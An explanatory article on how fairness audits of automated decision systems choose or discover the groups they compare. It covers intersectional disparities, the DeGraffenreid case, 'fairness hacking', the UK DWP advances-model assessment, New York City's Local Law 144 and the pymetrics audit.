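# Choosing or discovering the groups that a fairness audit examines

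## What a fairness audit tests, and the difference between confirming and locating a disparity

A fairness audit tests whether an automated system's outputs or errors differ between groups of people. Banks, employers, hospitals and courts use such systems to score loan applicants, sort job applications, read medical images and estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Most of these systems use machine learning, which means that software, rather than a programmer, derives the decision rule from past records. Such a rule can treat women, older people or a racial minority worse than others without anyone intending it. Companies audit their own systems, and regulators, journalists and academic researchers audit them from outside.

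Part of the pressure to audit comes from the law. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age or religion, and the European Union's AI Act requires monitoring for bias in several kinds of application. A protected attribute is a characteristic on which the law forbids discrimination. An audit mainly reports on disparities, which are measured differences in outcomes or error rates between a group and everyone else.

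Someone has to decide which groups to compare before the auditor measures anything. That choice can determine whether a system passes. It may pass when the auditor compares men with women and fail when the auditor compares women over 60 with everyone else.

### The auditor's data and the two common metrics

An auditor usually starts from a log with one row per person. Each row records the system's decision and some of the person's characteristics, such as age, sex, occupation or postcode. Sometimes it also records the true outcome, such as whether the borrower repaid or the patient was ill. The auditor does not need to see how the system works. But the log is often incomplete. A lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, and many companies do not record their customers' race.

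From the log the auditor computes a fairness metric, the quantity to compare between groups. The simplest is statistical parity, which holds when every group receives a given decision at the same rate. Von Zahn, Hinz and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Locating disparities in machine learning*, measure departures from it like this, where Y is the decision and G the group:

statistical parity difference = P(Y = y | in G) − P(Y = y | outside G)

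Suppose a lender approves 120 of 400 applicants under 30 and 300 of 600 older applicants. The approval rates are 30% and 50%, so the younger group's rate is 20 percentage points lower.

Equalized odds looks at mistakes instead, and so the auditor needs the true outcomes. It holds when every group has the same false positive rate (FPR) and the same false negative rate (FNR). The usual summary averages the two gaps:

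absolute odds difference = ½ × ( |FPR in G − FPR outside G| + |FNR in G − FNR outside G| )

COMPAS is a tool that scores American criminal defendants for their risk of reoffending. A false positive is a defendant labelled high risk who does not reoffend, and a false negative is one labelled low risk who does. In the data that von Zahn and colleagues examined, the false positive rate for African American defendants was 22.7 percentage points higher than for everyone else, and the false negative rate was 21.1 points lower. The metric is therefore ½ × (0.227 + 0.211) = 0.219. Because the formula drops the signs, this value does not show which group the errors favour. White and Asian defendants taken together have a value of 0.139 in the same data, but their false positive rate is lower than everyone else's and their false negative rate is higher, so the errors for them tend towards leniency.

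The two metrics can disagree, and under certain mathematical conditions no system can satisfy several common metrics at once. Statistical parity matters in many legal frameworks, but it does not allow for differences in rates that have an acceptable reason, so a disparity alone does not prove discrimination. *FairTest* (Tramèr, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2015) cites Berkeley's 1973 graduate admissions, where the overall rates seemed to disfavour women but individual departments showed either no bias or a bias in favour of women. The department each person applied to accounted for the gap.

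Chance also produces gaps, so an auditor asks how often a gap at least as large as the observed one would appear if the system treated both groups alike. A common tool for this is the chi-squared test. For the lender's 1,000 applicants, the test statistic is about 39, and chance alone would produce a value above 10.8 only one time in a thousand. With 100 applicants and the same rates (12 of 40 against 30 of 60), the statistic falls to 3.9, barely above the customary threshold of 3.84. With 50 applicants it is about 2, and the same 20-point gap is no longer statistically significant. Narrow groups have few members, so audits of them often face this problem.

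### Confirming and locating

So far, we have assumed that someone names a group, such as "applicants under 30" or "African American defendants", before looking at the data. A confirmatory test then checks whether there is a disparity for that group and measures its size. A subgroup search doesn't require anyone to name a group in advance. It takes the log and a metric, and returns a description of the people for whom the metric shows a disparity, such as "women over 60".

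The distinction between confirming and locating a disparity, in this form, comes from von Zahn and colleagues, who used it to explain why they built a search algorithm. They reviewed earlier tools and found that most could "merely confirm (or reject)" a disparity that a practitioner had defined. They argue that having practitioners pick the groups by hand is "highly subjective and prone to manipulation", and give the example of an auditor who leaves some groups out on purpose. An honest auditor may fail to think of a group, while a dishonest one may omit it because the result would be embarrassing. The paper asserts both problems without documenting either. It contains no case of a manipulated list and no measurement of how much such a list could change an audit's verdict. The claim is plausible but needs evidence from elsewhere.

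The line between the two procedures is also less sharp than the argument suggests. FairTest, one of the tools that the review puts on the confirming side, falls between them. Its user names a protected attribute, and the software then searches for the parts of the population in which that attribute matters most. Tramèr and colleagues tried it on a simulation of an online shop that gave discounts to customers living within 20 miles of a competitor's store. Among 494,436 simulated customers, 6% of those earning under $50,000 paid the high price, as did 6% of those earning more, so a confirmatory test of income would have found almost no disparity. But among white Californians, 8% of the lower earners paid the high price against 4% of the higher earners, and among Black men in New York the figures were 4% and 1%. The user had to choose income as the attribute to test, but the software found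 these subgroups without being told where to look. The tool's designers also had a different user in mind. They wrote it for "honest developers" who want to find their own mistakes, and set aside the problem of applications built to conceal unfair effects.

A disparity found by a search still needs to be confirmed. Von Zahn and colleagues describe their search algorithm as a way to generate hypotheses, which experts in the field, in law and in ethics should then inspect. The algorithm also tests each group it finds on data it did not use in the search. This second step is effectively a confirmatory test, but its hypothesis comes from the search instead of being chosen beforehand.

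### A disparity that neither race nor gender reveals

The case for searching rests largely on disparities that no single attribute brings to light. Von Zahn and colleagues constructed one to try out their algorithm. They generated 10,000 imaginary people of two races and two genders, so that each of the four combinations held about 2,500, and gave opposite corners of the table the same chance of a favourable outcome. In one version of the data the rates are these:

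| | Gender 1 | Gender 2 | Both genders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race 1 | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| Race 2 | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An auditor who tests by race finds a rate of 50% in both groups, and testing by gender gives the same result. Both tests are correct, but half of the population has a 30% chance and the other half has a 70% chance. A search that includes combinations of race and gender will find the gap of 40 points between neighbouring cells. The size of the gap depends on the comparison. The formula for statistical parity compares a group with everyone else, so people of race 1 and gender 1, whose rate is 30%, are compared with an average of 56.7% in the other three cells, a difference of −26.7 points.

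An intersectional disparity appears for a combination of attributes and may disappear when an auditor tests each attribute alone. A system that is fair to every listed group but unfair to a combination of them is the standard example of what computer scientists call fairness gerrymandering.

The example is simplified in two ways. With only four cells, an auditor could name them all, and a confirmatory test of "race 1, gender 1" would have caught the disparity. Naming every group becomes impractical when the log has dozens of attributes and millions of combinations. The perfect cancellation also depends on the four cells being equal in size. If the cell for race 1 and gender 1 had twice as many people, the overall rate for race 1 would fall to 43.3% while race 2 stayed at 50%. A test by race would then show a gap of 6.7 points, much smaller than the real one. Real populations are seldom balanced,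 so single-attribute tests will often detect some disparity, though they may badly understate it.

### The General Motors case

Writers on the subject usually cite a real lawsuit, which five Black women brought in 1975 against General Motors and their union over an assembly plant in St. Louis. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit set out the largely undisputed facts in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977). Before 1970 the plant employed one Black woman, a janitor. It hired 6 Black women as hourly production workers in 1970, 11 in 1971, none in 1972 and 137 in 1973, and by late 1973 it had 155 among about 8,500 employees. In January 1974, after a recession began, the company laid off the workers it had hired last, and the workforce fell from 8,561 to 6,378. About a quarter of all workers lost their jobs, including every Black woman except the janitor.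 The plaintiffs argued that layoffs by seniority carried the earlier discrimination forward, because the company had refused to hire Black women and was now dismissing them for having arrived late.

In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc* (1976), District Judge Wangelin ruled that the women could allege race discrimination or sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both". The sex claim failed, partly because the company had employed women before the Civil Rights Act of 1964 took effect. The judge thought the race claim belonged with another suit already pending against the company. The judge also worried about new protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination", a concern that designers of audits would recognise.

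Kimberlé Crenshaw, the legal scholar who made the ruling famous, pointed out in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989) that the women whose employment defeated the sex claim were white. Under the court's reasoning, white women's experience defined sex discrimination and Black men's experience defined race discrimination, so the law protected Black women only where their treatment matched that of one group or the other. In an auditor's terms, the judge accepted a list of two groups, "Black workers" and "women", that left out Black women, the group that had brought the complaint.

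Von Zahn and colleagues go further and present the plant as a real example of the two-by-two table. They write that the company hired Black men for the production line and white women as clerks, and that neither race nor gender alone showed any discrimination. Their source is Crenshaw's 2015 newspaper article *Why intersectionality can’t wait*, which recounts how the plaintiffs described the division of jobs. The court record does not support this stronger version. General Motors conceded that until May 1970 it had kept all women off the assembly line except in areas where they could go home after nine hours, and it cited state labour laws. The exception was mainly the cushion room, where workers made seats and upholstery, and no Black woman worked there. A test by sex alone would therefore have found a very large gap. There was evidence of discrimination by race too, since plaintiffs in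 a separate race suit against the same plant won part of their case, as Crenshaw notes. The case is good evidence that a fixed list of categories can leave out the people who were harmed, but it gives little support to the idea that disparities in real workplaces cancel out as neatly as they do in the table.

The Eighth Circuit declined to endorse all of the district court's reasoning, upheld part of the judgment on other grounds and sent part of the case back. By 1980 another federal appeals court had held, contrary to the district court's rule, that the Civil Rights Act's ban on employment discrimination protects Black women as a distinct group.

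Recognising a narrower group can leave too few people to prove a disparity, as with the lender with 50 applicants. Crenshaw illustrates this problem with *Moore v. Hughes Helicopter*. The court refused to let a Black woman represent all women or all Black employees, so she had to prove a disparity in promotions from the figures for Black women alone. There were so few Black women that two more promotions to supervisor would have brought the number up to the expected level, and the court found that the employer had no case to answer.

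### What "unsupervised" means

In machine learning, a supervised method learns from examples labelled with the right answer, and an unsupervised method looks for structure without such labels. In fairness auditing, "unsupervised" means that the data does not record which sensitive group each person belongs to, such as their race or sex. An unsupervised audit may still use the system's decisions, and the true outcomes where they exist, to guide the search towards people whom the system treats differently.

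An auditor could sort applicants into clusters by income, postcode and job, without looking at the decisions, and then compare approval rates between clusters. But Tramèr and colleagues warn that clusters formed without any measure of discrimination may miss important effects. Cluster boundaries chosen this way may not fall where treatment changes.

A search need not be unsupervised in this sense. The algorithm of von Zahn and colleagues doesn't need anyone to name a group, but it uses race and sex from the log like any other characteristic. They acknowledge that it cannot locate a disparity by sexual orientation if nobody recorded sexual orientation.

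### Who should name the groups

There are four competing positions on how to choose the groups. One is to fix the list before looking at the data, usually by taking the protected attributes from the law, so that every system faces the same test. Another is to check every combination of the protected attributes, which would include Black women even if nobody had thought to examine them as a group. Von Zahn and colleagues would have an algorithm search the data for groups, and some versions of this approach use no demographic columns. Finally, outsiders could nominate the groups, including people the system judges, who may already suspect that it treats them badly.

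## How the choice of groups can change an audit's verdict

Suppose an employer uses software to select applicants for interview. It selects 250 of 500 applicants under 40 (50%), 180 of 300 aged 40 to 54 (60%), and 70 of 200 aged 55 and over (35%). An auditor who compares the oldest applicants with everyone else finds selection rates of 35% and 53.75%, a gap of 18.75 points. The chi-squared statistic is 22.5, far above the usual threshold of 3.84, so chance is a poor explanation. The gap also fails the four-fifths rule, a common yardstick that flags a group whose rate is less than 80% of the comparison group's, because the ratio here is 65%.

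That auditor would fail the software. Other auditors could pass it using the same 1,000 records, and most of the choices that would lead them to do so can be reasonably justified.

### Leaving a group out, merging it, or moving the boundary

The crudest method is to leave out the oldest applicants. An auditor might argue that people near retirement apply for different jobs and so make a poor comparison. The remaining selection rates are 50% for applicants under 40 and 60% for those aged 40 to 54. Their ratio is 83%, which satisfies the four-fifths rule, and a reader would conclude that the software, if anything, favours older applicants.

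Merging hides the disparity without removing anyone. If the auditor puts all applicants over 40 into one group, its rate is the average of the two older bands, weighted by their size:

rate for 40 and over = (300 × 60% + 200 × 35%) / 500 = 50%

This equals the rate for younger applicants, so the gap is zero. The middle band has 30 more interviews than it would at the overall rate of 50%, and the oldest band has 30 fewer, so the differences cancel. This depends on the sizes of the bands. If the oldest band had only 100 people, the merged rate would be 53.75%, and older applicants would appear to have an advantage.

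With a continuous attribute such as age, merging can look like a routine decision about where to draw a line. Suppose that 100 of the 300 people in the middle band are aged 50 to 54 and that the software selects 60% of them too. Three cut-points then give three different results:

| Cut-point | Rate below the cut | Rate at or above it | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50% | 50% | 0 points | 1.00 |
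| 50 | 52.9% | 43.3% | −9.5 points | 0.82 |
| 55 | 53.75% | 35% | −18.75 points | 0.65 |

Only the cut at 55 breaks the four-fifths rule. The cut at 40 gives the most favorable result, yet an honest American auditor would probably choose it because the US Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects workers from the age of 40. Auditors can also choose where to divide people by income, distance from a city or length of credit history, usually without a statute to suggest a boundary.

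### Dropping small groups and testing one attribute at a time

Rates in small groups vary widely by chance, so auditors may reasonably set a minimum group size for reporting. A group of 200 people would meet any sensible minimum. But if the auditor divides it into five narrow age bands of 40 people, with 14 selected in each, and then applies a minimum of 50, the results will omit all five bands.

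Dividing people into bands can hide a disparity even when the audit sets no minimum group size. When the auditor compares each band with everyone else, the chi-squared statistic is 3.75, just under the significance threshold. None of the five tests is statistically significant, although the disadvantage is clear when the 200 people are analysed together. An audit can therefore miss a disparity because its groups are too narrow, as well as because they are too broad.

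Testing attributes only one at a time is probably the commonest of these choices, and the easiest to make innocently. Suppose the applicants divide by sex like this:

| | Men selected | Women selected |
|---|---|---|
| Under 55 | 200 of 400 (50%) | 230 of 400 (57.5%) |
| 55 and over | 50 of 100 (50%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| All ages | 250 of 500 (50%) | 250 of 500 (50%) |

Tests by sex and by age with the cut at 40 find no gap, but women over 55 have a 20% chance of an interview, compared with 53.3% for everyone else. Moving the age cut to 55 reveals a gap only slightly more than half as large, because it averages these women with men over 55, whom the software treats like most other applicants.

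### Adding attributes until the gap no longer counts

An auditor can also hide a disparity by testing more groups. When someone tests many groups, chance alone will produce some apparent disparities, so statisticians demand stronger evidence from each test. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With one test, the auditor accepts a gap as real if chance would produce one as large less than 5% of the time. With 100 tests, the limit for each falls to 0.05%, and a real disparity may no longer meet it.

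An auditor who wants a clean result can exploit this by adding attributes that nobody suspects of mattering, such as birth month or the first letter of a surname. How well this works depends on the amount of data. Among the 1,000 applicants, chance would produce a gap like the one at 55 about twice in a million tries, so the auditor would need roughly 24,000 tests to keep it from being flagged. Ten yes-or-no attributes would supply more than enough, since they yield 59,048 groups if the auditor counts every combination. With 200 applicants and the same rates, chance would produce the gap 3.4% of the time. Adding one irrelevant attribute would then be enough, because the limit for two tests is 2.5%.

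### Fairness hacking

Meding and Hagendorff (2023), in *Fairness Hacking*, named this practice after p-hacking, in which researchers try one analysis after another until a result becomes statistically significant. They describe intra-metric fairness hacking, in which the auditor keeps one metric and adds or removes attributes, and an inter-metric form, in which the auditor keeps one attribute, tries several metrics and reports only the one with the desired result.

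To show the intra-metric form, Meding and Hagendorff simulated 100 people with 1,000 random yes-or-no attributes and a hypothetical algorithm that is right 75% of the time for everybody, whatever their attributes. Chance still produces gaps in measured error rates between groups, in both directions. When an attribute splits the 100 people evenly, the gap exceeds 17 percentage points about one time in twenty, or for about 50 of the 1,000 attributes. Meding and Hagendorff imagine two loan applicants, Alice and Bob, who belong to opposite groups on every attribute. Each can pick attributes on which the algorithm seems biased against them, and an outsider who wants to defend the algorithm can pick attributes with no gap.

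The paper recommends correcting for the number of tests. For 1,000 attributes, the Bonferroni correction raises the threshold for flagging a gap from 17 points to about 35. This removes nearly all the false alarms, but it would usually also dismiss a real gap of 25 points. An auditor can therefore use this standard protection against false findings to hide a real disparity, though the paper mainly discusses the protection.

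The inter-metric form doesn't depend on chance. A second simulation, in which the algorithm's accuracy differed by 70 percentage points between two groups, compared 12 metrics with corrected confidence intervals. Several metrics showed a significant bias, but statistical parity, base rates and average odds did not. For example, suppose half the people in each group deserve a loan. In group A, the lender approves 90% of the deserving and 10% of the others. In group B, it approves 20% of the deserving and 80% of the others. Accuracy is 90% in group A and 20% in group B, yet the lender approves half of each group, so statistical parity holds. Average odds is the mean of the signed gaps in true and false positive rates, which are −70 and +70 points here, so it is zero. The absolute odds difference, which ignores the signs, is 70 points.

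### The medical expenditure data

Meding and Hagendorff then used real data from the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, which researchers often use to study fairness. They trained a simple model to predict how much medical care each patient would use, and it was right for 86.4% of held-out patients. The data contained 134 yes-or-no attributes on which an auditor could compare groups. For race, they calculated the gap on three metrics, with a 95% confidence interval before and after correcting for 134 tests. Equal opportunity here is the gap in true positive rates, and the error rate is the share of wrong predictions.

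| Metric | Gap by race | Interval before correction | Interval after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | −12.1% | −23.8% to −0.3% | −33.4% to 9.3% |
| Error rate | −6.4% | −10.1% to −2.7% | −13.1% to 0.4% |
| Statistical parity | −8.4% | −11.8% to −5.0% | −14.6% to −2.2% |

An interval that includes zero means that the gap is not statistically significant. Before correction all three gaps are significant, and afterwards only the gap in statistical parity is. (The paper's text describes the error-rate gap as still significant, but the corrected interval includes zero.)

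The result depends on what the auditor set out to test. An auditor who went through all 134 attributes and then singled out race should correct for all of them. But almost any auditor would name race beforehand, and the uncorrected interval is the right one for a single planned test. Correcting for just one more attribute would make the equal opportunity gap non-significant, while the error-rate gap would remain significant until the auditor had tested somewhere between 50 and 100 attributes.

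Switching metrics changed the direction of the apparent bias. On race, 4 of the 12 metrics pointed to a bias against white patients and 8 to a bias against Black patients. On widowhood, 2 pointed to a bias against widowed people and 10 to a bias against everyone else. These counts assign every metric to one side or the other regardless of statistical significance, but they show how much choice an auditor has. As far as Meding and Hagendorff knew, none of the standard fairness software packages calculated confidence intervals by default.

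### Critics can do it too

P-hackers nearly always want a significant result, but fairness hackers may want either outcome, as Meding and Hagendorff point out. This is because a company gains if an audit finds no disparity, while its opponents gain if the audit finds one.

In the interview example, a critic could leave out the applicants under 40 and report 60% against 35%, widening the gap from 18.75 to 25 percentage points. A campaigner for young workers could leave out the oldest applicants and report that the software favors the middle-aged over the young, by 60% to 50%. Both would be quoting accurate figures. Even if the software treats every group equally, a critic who tests 20 unrelated attributes at the 5% significance level has a 64% chance of finding at least one significant disparity, and could publish only that result.

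The cutoff at age 55 raises the same suspicion. The employer could argue that the auditor tried every age from 25 to 65 and reported the one with the worst result. The published figure would be the same either way, so a reader could not tell whether this had happened unless the auditor had registered the groups beforehand.

This shows that fairness hacking is possible, and easy for anyone with the data, but there is little evidence that people actually do it. Meding and Hagendorff call the dispute over COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool for American defendants, arguably the most famous case, but write that they cannot assert that either side did it intentionally. The news organisation ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were more likely than white defendants to have received a medium or high score. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that Black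 and white defendants with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend. Both statements can be true when the groups' overall reoffending rates differ, and each side may simply have believed that its own metric was the right one. The paper documents no case of a company or a critic choosing groups to get a verdict.

### A real audit with one protected characteristic out of nine

It is easier to document that an audit left out a group than to document why. The UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age on low incomes. New claimants can ask for an advance before their first payment. Since May 2022, the department has used a machine learning model to flag requests that may be fraudulent, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). A caseworker reviews each flagged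 request, without knowing whether the model referred it, and decides whether to pay.

DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) assesses the fairness of this system for the year to March 2025, when the department paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion. British equality law lists nine protected characteristics, and the department tested only age. It did not test disability, gender reassignment, marriage and civil partnership, pregnancy and maternity, race, religion or belief, sex, or sexual orientation.

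DWP's stated reason was missing data. Universal Credit claimants can answer an optional equality questionnaire, and DWP analyses a characteristic only if at least 70% of the relevant people have answered. Among claimants whom the model had flagged, the share who gave an answer other than "prefer not to say" was below 70%. Age was available because every claimant supplies a date of birth. The reason is statistically respectable, since people who skip a question about ethnicity may differ from those who answer it, and a confidence interval does not measure that kind of error. DWP also uses the 70% rule when it publishes Universal Credit equality data, so it appears not to have devised the rule for this audit. Nothing in these documents shows that DWP left characteristics out to avoid an awkward result. Whatever the motive, the assessment cannot show whether the model treats women or ethnic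 minorities worse.

The department divided age into six bands and published all of them, the opposite of what someone trying to hide a disparity would do. It compared each band with the largest group, people aged 35 to 44, on how often the model referred a request for review and how often a caseworker then refused the referred request. The department counts such a refusal as a correct referral.

| Age | Likelihood of referral, relative to ages 35 to 44 | Likelihood that a referral was correct, relative to ages 35 to 44 |
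|---|---|---|
| 16 to 24 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| 25 to 34 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| 45 to 54 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| 55 to 65 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| 66 and over | 49.24 | 0.23 |

The model referred claimants aged 55 to 65 nearly three times as often as the comparison group, and those referrals were much less likely to be correct. The share of their requests that were needlessly reviewed was therefore more than 2.8 times as high. The National Audit Office notes that a review requires claimants to find and supply extra evidence, even if they are eventually paid; the median delay was one day.

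The figure of 49 for the oldest claimants should be treated with caution. People over 66 can get Universal Credit only in unusual circumstances, such as through a younger partner, and they made up 0.1% of the data. Many auditors would have dropped such a small group or merged it with the band below, which would have removed the most extreme number from the assessment. DWP kept the group and added a warning.

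The department did not test combinations of characteristics. It explained that it had data on only one protected characteristic, age, and so had nothing to combine it with, though it conceded that a disparity on one characteristic might come from its intersection with another. But it also had data on nationality, whether the claim came from a couple, and whether the claimant had reported an illness. It could have crossed these with age to examine, for example, non-UK nationals over 55.

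### How the labels and the pass mark affected the result

DWP classed those three further characteristics as not protected and warned readers against using them as proxies for marriage, disability or race. Its classification of nationality is debatable, because the Equality Act 2010 defines race to include nationality. An earlier internal analysis, from February 2024, seems to have used the labels differently. According to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*, it found statistically significant disparities for "all the protected characteristics analysed", including age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department did not publish that analysis, saying that publication would help fraudsters, but the Public Law Project obtained it through a freedom of information request. In *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights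 at Risk*, the campaign group Big Brother Watch objects that nationality, relationship status and reported illness serve as proxies for ethnicity, marital status and disability. The number of protected characteristics that show a disparity therefore depends partly on how the auditor labels the data.

The two measures also give different results for nationality. The model referred non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals, and the referrals were about equally likely to be correct (0.97, not a significant difference). An auditor would pass the model based on the accuracy of referrals alone but fail it based on referral rates alone. DWP reported both measures and treated the mismatch as a reason to retrain the model.

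The department's test for a good outcome is less strict than it first appears. An outcome passes if the two measures are both above 1 or both below it. The model referred couples 0.83 times as often as single people, and those referrals were 0.24 times as likely to be correct, so the department recorded a good outcome. But for the same number of requests, the model caught only about a fifth as many from couples that a caseworker went on to refuse. If more than about a fifth of single people's referrals were correct, a figure the assessment does not give, then couples went through needless reviews more often than single people did. Claimants aged 45 to 54 failed the same test because their referrals were 0.86 times as likely to be correct while their referral ratio was above 1.

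DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns of discrimination" and that it was reasonable to keep using the model while retraining it to reduce the disparities by age and nationality.

### The position in 2026

In December 2025, DWP published a transparency record that refers readers with questions about sensitive attributes to the July assessment. DWP withheld the model's design and most details of its data from the record. In July 2026, the department wrote to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee about how effective the model is (*Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions*, 2026).

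The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, had meanwhile looked into possible bias by nationality. The IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) records that it closed the inquiry in August 2026 without further action. Classified information had satisfied the IMA that nationality is not a risk factor in the model, and it concluded that EU citizens face no increased risk of disadvantage. The finding about the model does not establish that conclusion, because a model that never uses nationality can still refer non-UK nationals more often through other details of their claims. The department's own figure of 2.27 shows that this model did refer them more often. But the figure doesn't show whether this was true of EU citizens, because it merges them with all other non-UK nationals. Their rate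 could be well above or below the merged group's average, and the IMA published no separate figure.

In October 2026 the MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation since 2023, and what the referral and outcome rates were by protected characteristic. DWP replied that it does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave no rates for any group (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). The advances model sends requests to a caseworker for review, which DWP evidently does not count as a direct referral for investigation. By November DWP was testing another model, which picks out existing Universal Credit claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). If DWP audits that model with the same questionnaire and 70% rule, race and sex may go untested there too.

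## The case for fixing the groups in advance

When the list of groups comes from a statute, or from a plan that the auditor files before seeing the data, nobody can adjust it to suit the result. The auditor cannot, for example, drop the oldest applicants, merge them with the middle-aged or move the age boundary from 55 to 40.

Meding and Hagendorff make a statistical version of this argument, that the remedies for p-hacking also work against auditors who add or remove attributes. One remedy is pre-registration, in which researchers publish their hypothesis and method before they collect data, so that readers can compare the plan with the report. A plan for an audit would name the attributes, the boundaries between groups and the metric. Readers would then notice if the auditor had dropped a group or moved a boundary. Meding and Hagendorff are less hopeful about stopping auditors from choosing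 whichever metric gives a favourable result, because they think countermeasures to that are still at an early stage.

Pre-registration is weaker in auditing than in drug trials, where the data do not exist when the researchers register. A company usually has its log already, so it can run every comparison in private and then register only the ones it passes. The registration shows when the company wrote the list, but not what it already knew. A list set by law avoids this problem, since legislators have not seen the company's log.

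A short list also needs less data. Suppose a tool selects 50% of one group and 40% of another. With a single planned test, an auditor needs about 385 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the gap. Testing 23 groups with the Bonferroni correction raises this number to about 750. Testing the 59,048 groups that ten yes-or-no attributes produce raises it to about 1,630, and few of those groups would have that many members.

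Fixing the groups in advance also has two practical advantages. If two vendors test the same groups with the same formula, an employer can compare their figures. And if the groups match those in discrimination law, a rejected applicant who finds a disparity in the published results has a recognised ground to sue.

### Local Law 144

New York City uses a fixed list of groups. Its Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring and promotion. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, explains that employers may not use this software unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results.

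The Rules of the City of New York's *§ 5-301 Bias Audit* set out the calculations. The auditor works out a selection rate for each sex, for each of seven racial or ethnic categories and for each of the 14 combinations, and then converts every rate into an impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the group with the highest rate

In the city's own example, a tool screens 2,571 applicants whose sex and race are known. It selects 667 of 1,390 men (48.0%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47.0%), so the impact ratio for women is 47.0 / 48.0 = 0.98. By race the lowest ratio is 0.84, for Black applicants. The combinations show wider gaps:

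| Category | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 215 of 412 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| Hispanic or Latino women | 82 of 190 | 43.2% | 0.83 |
| Black men | 95 of 226 | 42.0% | 0.81 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 7 of 17 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

When a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants.

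An auditor may leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. The published summary must then include a justification for the exclusion, the number of applicants in the category, and their selection or scoring rate.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum score. Federal agencies use the four-fifths rule as a rule of thumb, but Local Law 144 does not bar an employer from continuing to use a tool that scores 0.5. The department sends complaints of discrimination to the city's Commission on Human Rights, which enforces a separate law.

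The required list covers only sex, race and ethnicity. It omits age, disability, pregnancy and religion, although American law forbids employers to discriminate on any of these grounds.

### How the law has worked

The largest study of the results, *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), covers 116 audits found on company websites and published by 31 organisations between July 2023 and November 2024. About 53% of the audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. Those low ratios all came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined, so a list of groups based on sex alone would have missed them.

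Although the audits shared a formula, their results were not fully comparable. The formula divides by the highest rate, so no ratio should exceed 1. But 54% of the audits reported a ratio above 1, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. For scoring tools, the median may have little to do with the cut-off an employer uses. A tool could put equal shares of men and women above the median and still put far more men in the top tenth.

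Auditors also kept a good deal of freedom over the data, so they could still choose convenient data even though the list of groups was fixed. The law lets them pool records from several employers, and use test data when there are too few real records. Gerchick and colleagues found test data in 16% of audit reports. In some cases the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function, and such scores are no evidence of how the tool treats anyone.

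Some applicants did not state their race or sex. The city bars auditors from inferring either, and 83% of the audits lacked this information for some applicants. In the city's example, the tool also assessed 250 people of unknown sex or race. If all 250 were women whom the tool rejected, the impact ratio for women would fall from 0.98 to 0.81. If all were women whom the tool selected, the ratio would rise to 1.17. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could lie below 0.8. They accept that the worst case is unlikely. When they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the others, the figure fell to 28%.

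Compliance is hard to measure because employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool. Nearly all Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found audits for about 2% of these companies, but a missing audit does not prove a violation. An earlier study, *Null Compliance* (2024), takes its title from this problem.

Official reviewers have been harsher about the city than about employers. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called enforcement of the city's AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city department that enforces the law had found one problem in 32 published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. When the staff called the city's helpline to complain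 about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department agreed to carry out most of the recommendations.

The list has stayed the same. As of November 2025, the published rule showed no amendment since the city adopted it in 2023, and in September 2026 the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) still cited Local Law 144 as the city's law on hiring tools. Enforcement may soon change. The law firm WilmerHale, in *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), reports that the department has more money, more staff and a new data analysis division, and advises employers to inventory their automated hiring tools.

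### The pymetrics audit

A contract can fix the groups too. In 2020 pymetrics, a company that sells hiring software, paid Northeastern University for an audit, which Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues describe in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021). Four of the eight authors worked for pymetrics, though the paper states that the company did not alter the methods or results. Candidates play twelve short games, and a model estimates how closely their play resembles that of the employer's best employees. Pymetrics promised to deploy a model only if it satisfied the four-fifths rule.

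Both sides agreed on the scope before the work began. The auditors would check whether the software correctly applied the four-fifths rule to two sexes and five racial or ethnic categories, without questioning the rule or the categories. They would not test combinations such as Black men or Asian women, on the grounds that the federal employment regulator did not treat combinations as protected. That reason is debatable, because a federal appeals court had recognised Black women as a protected group four decades earlier.

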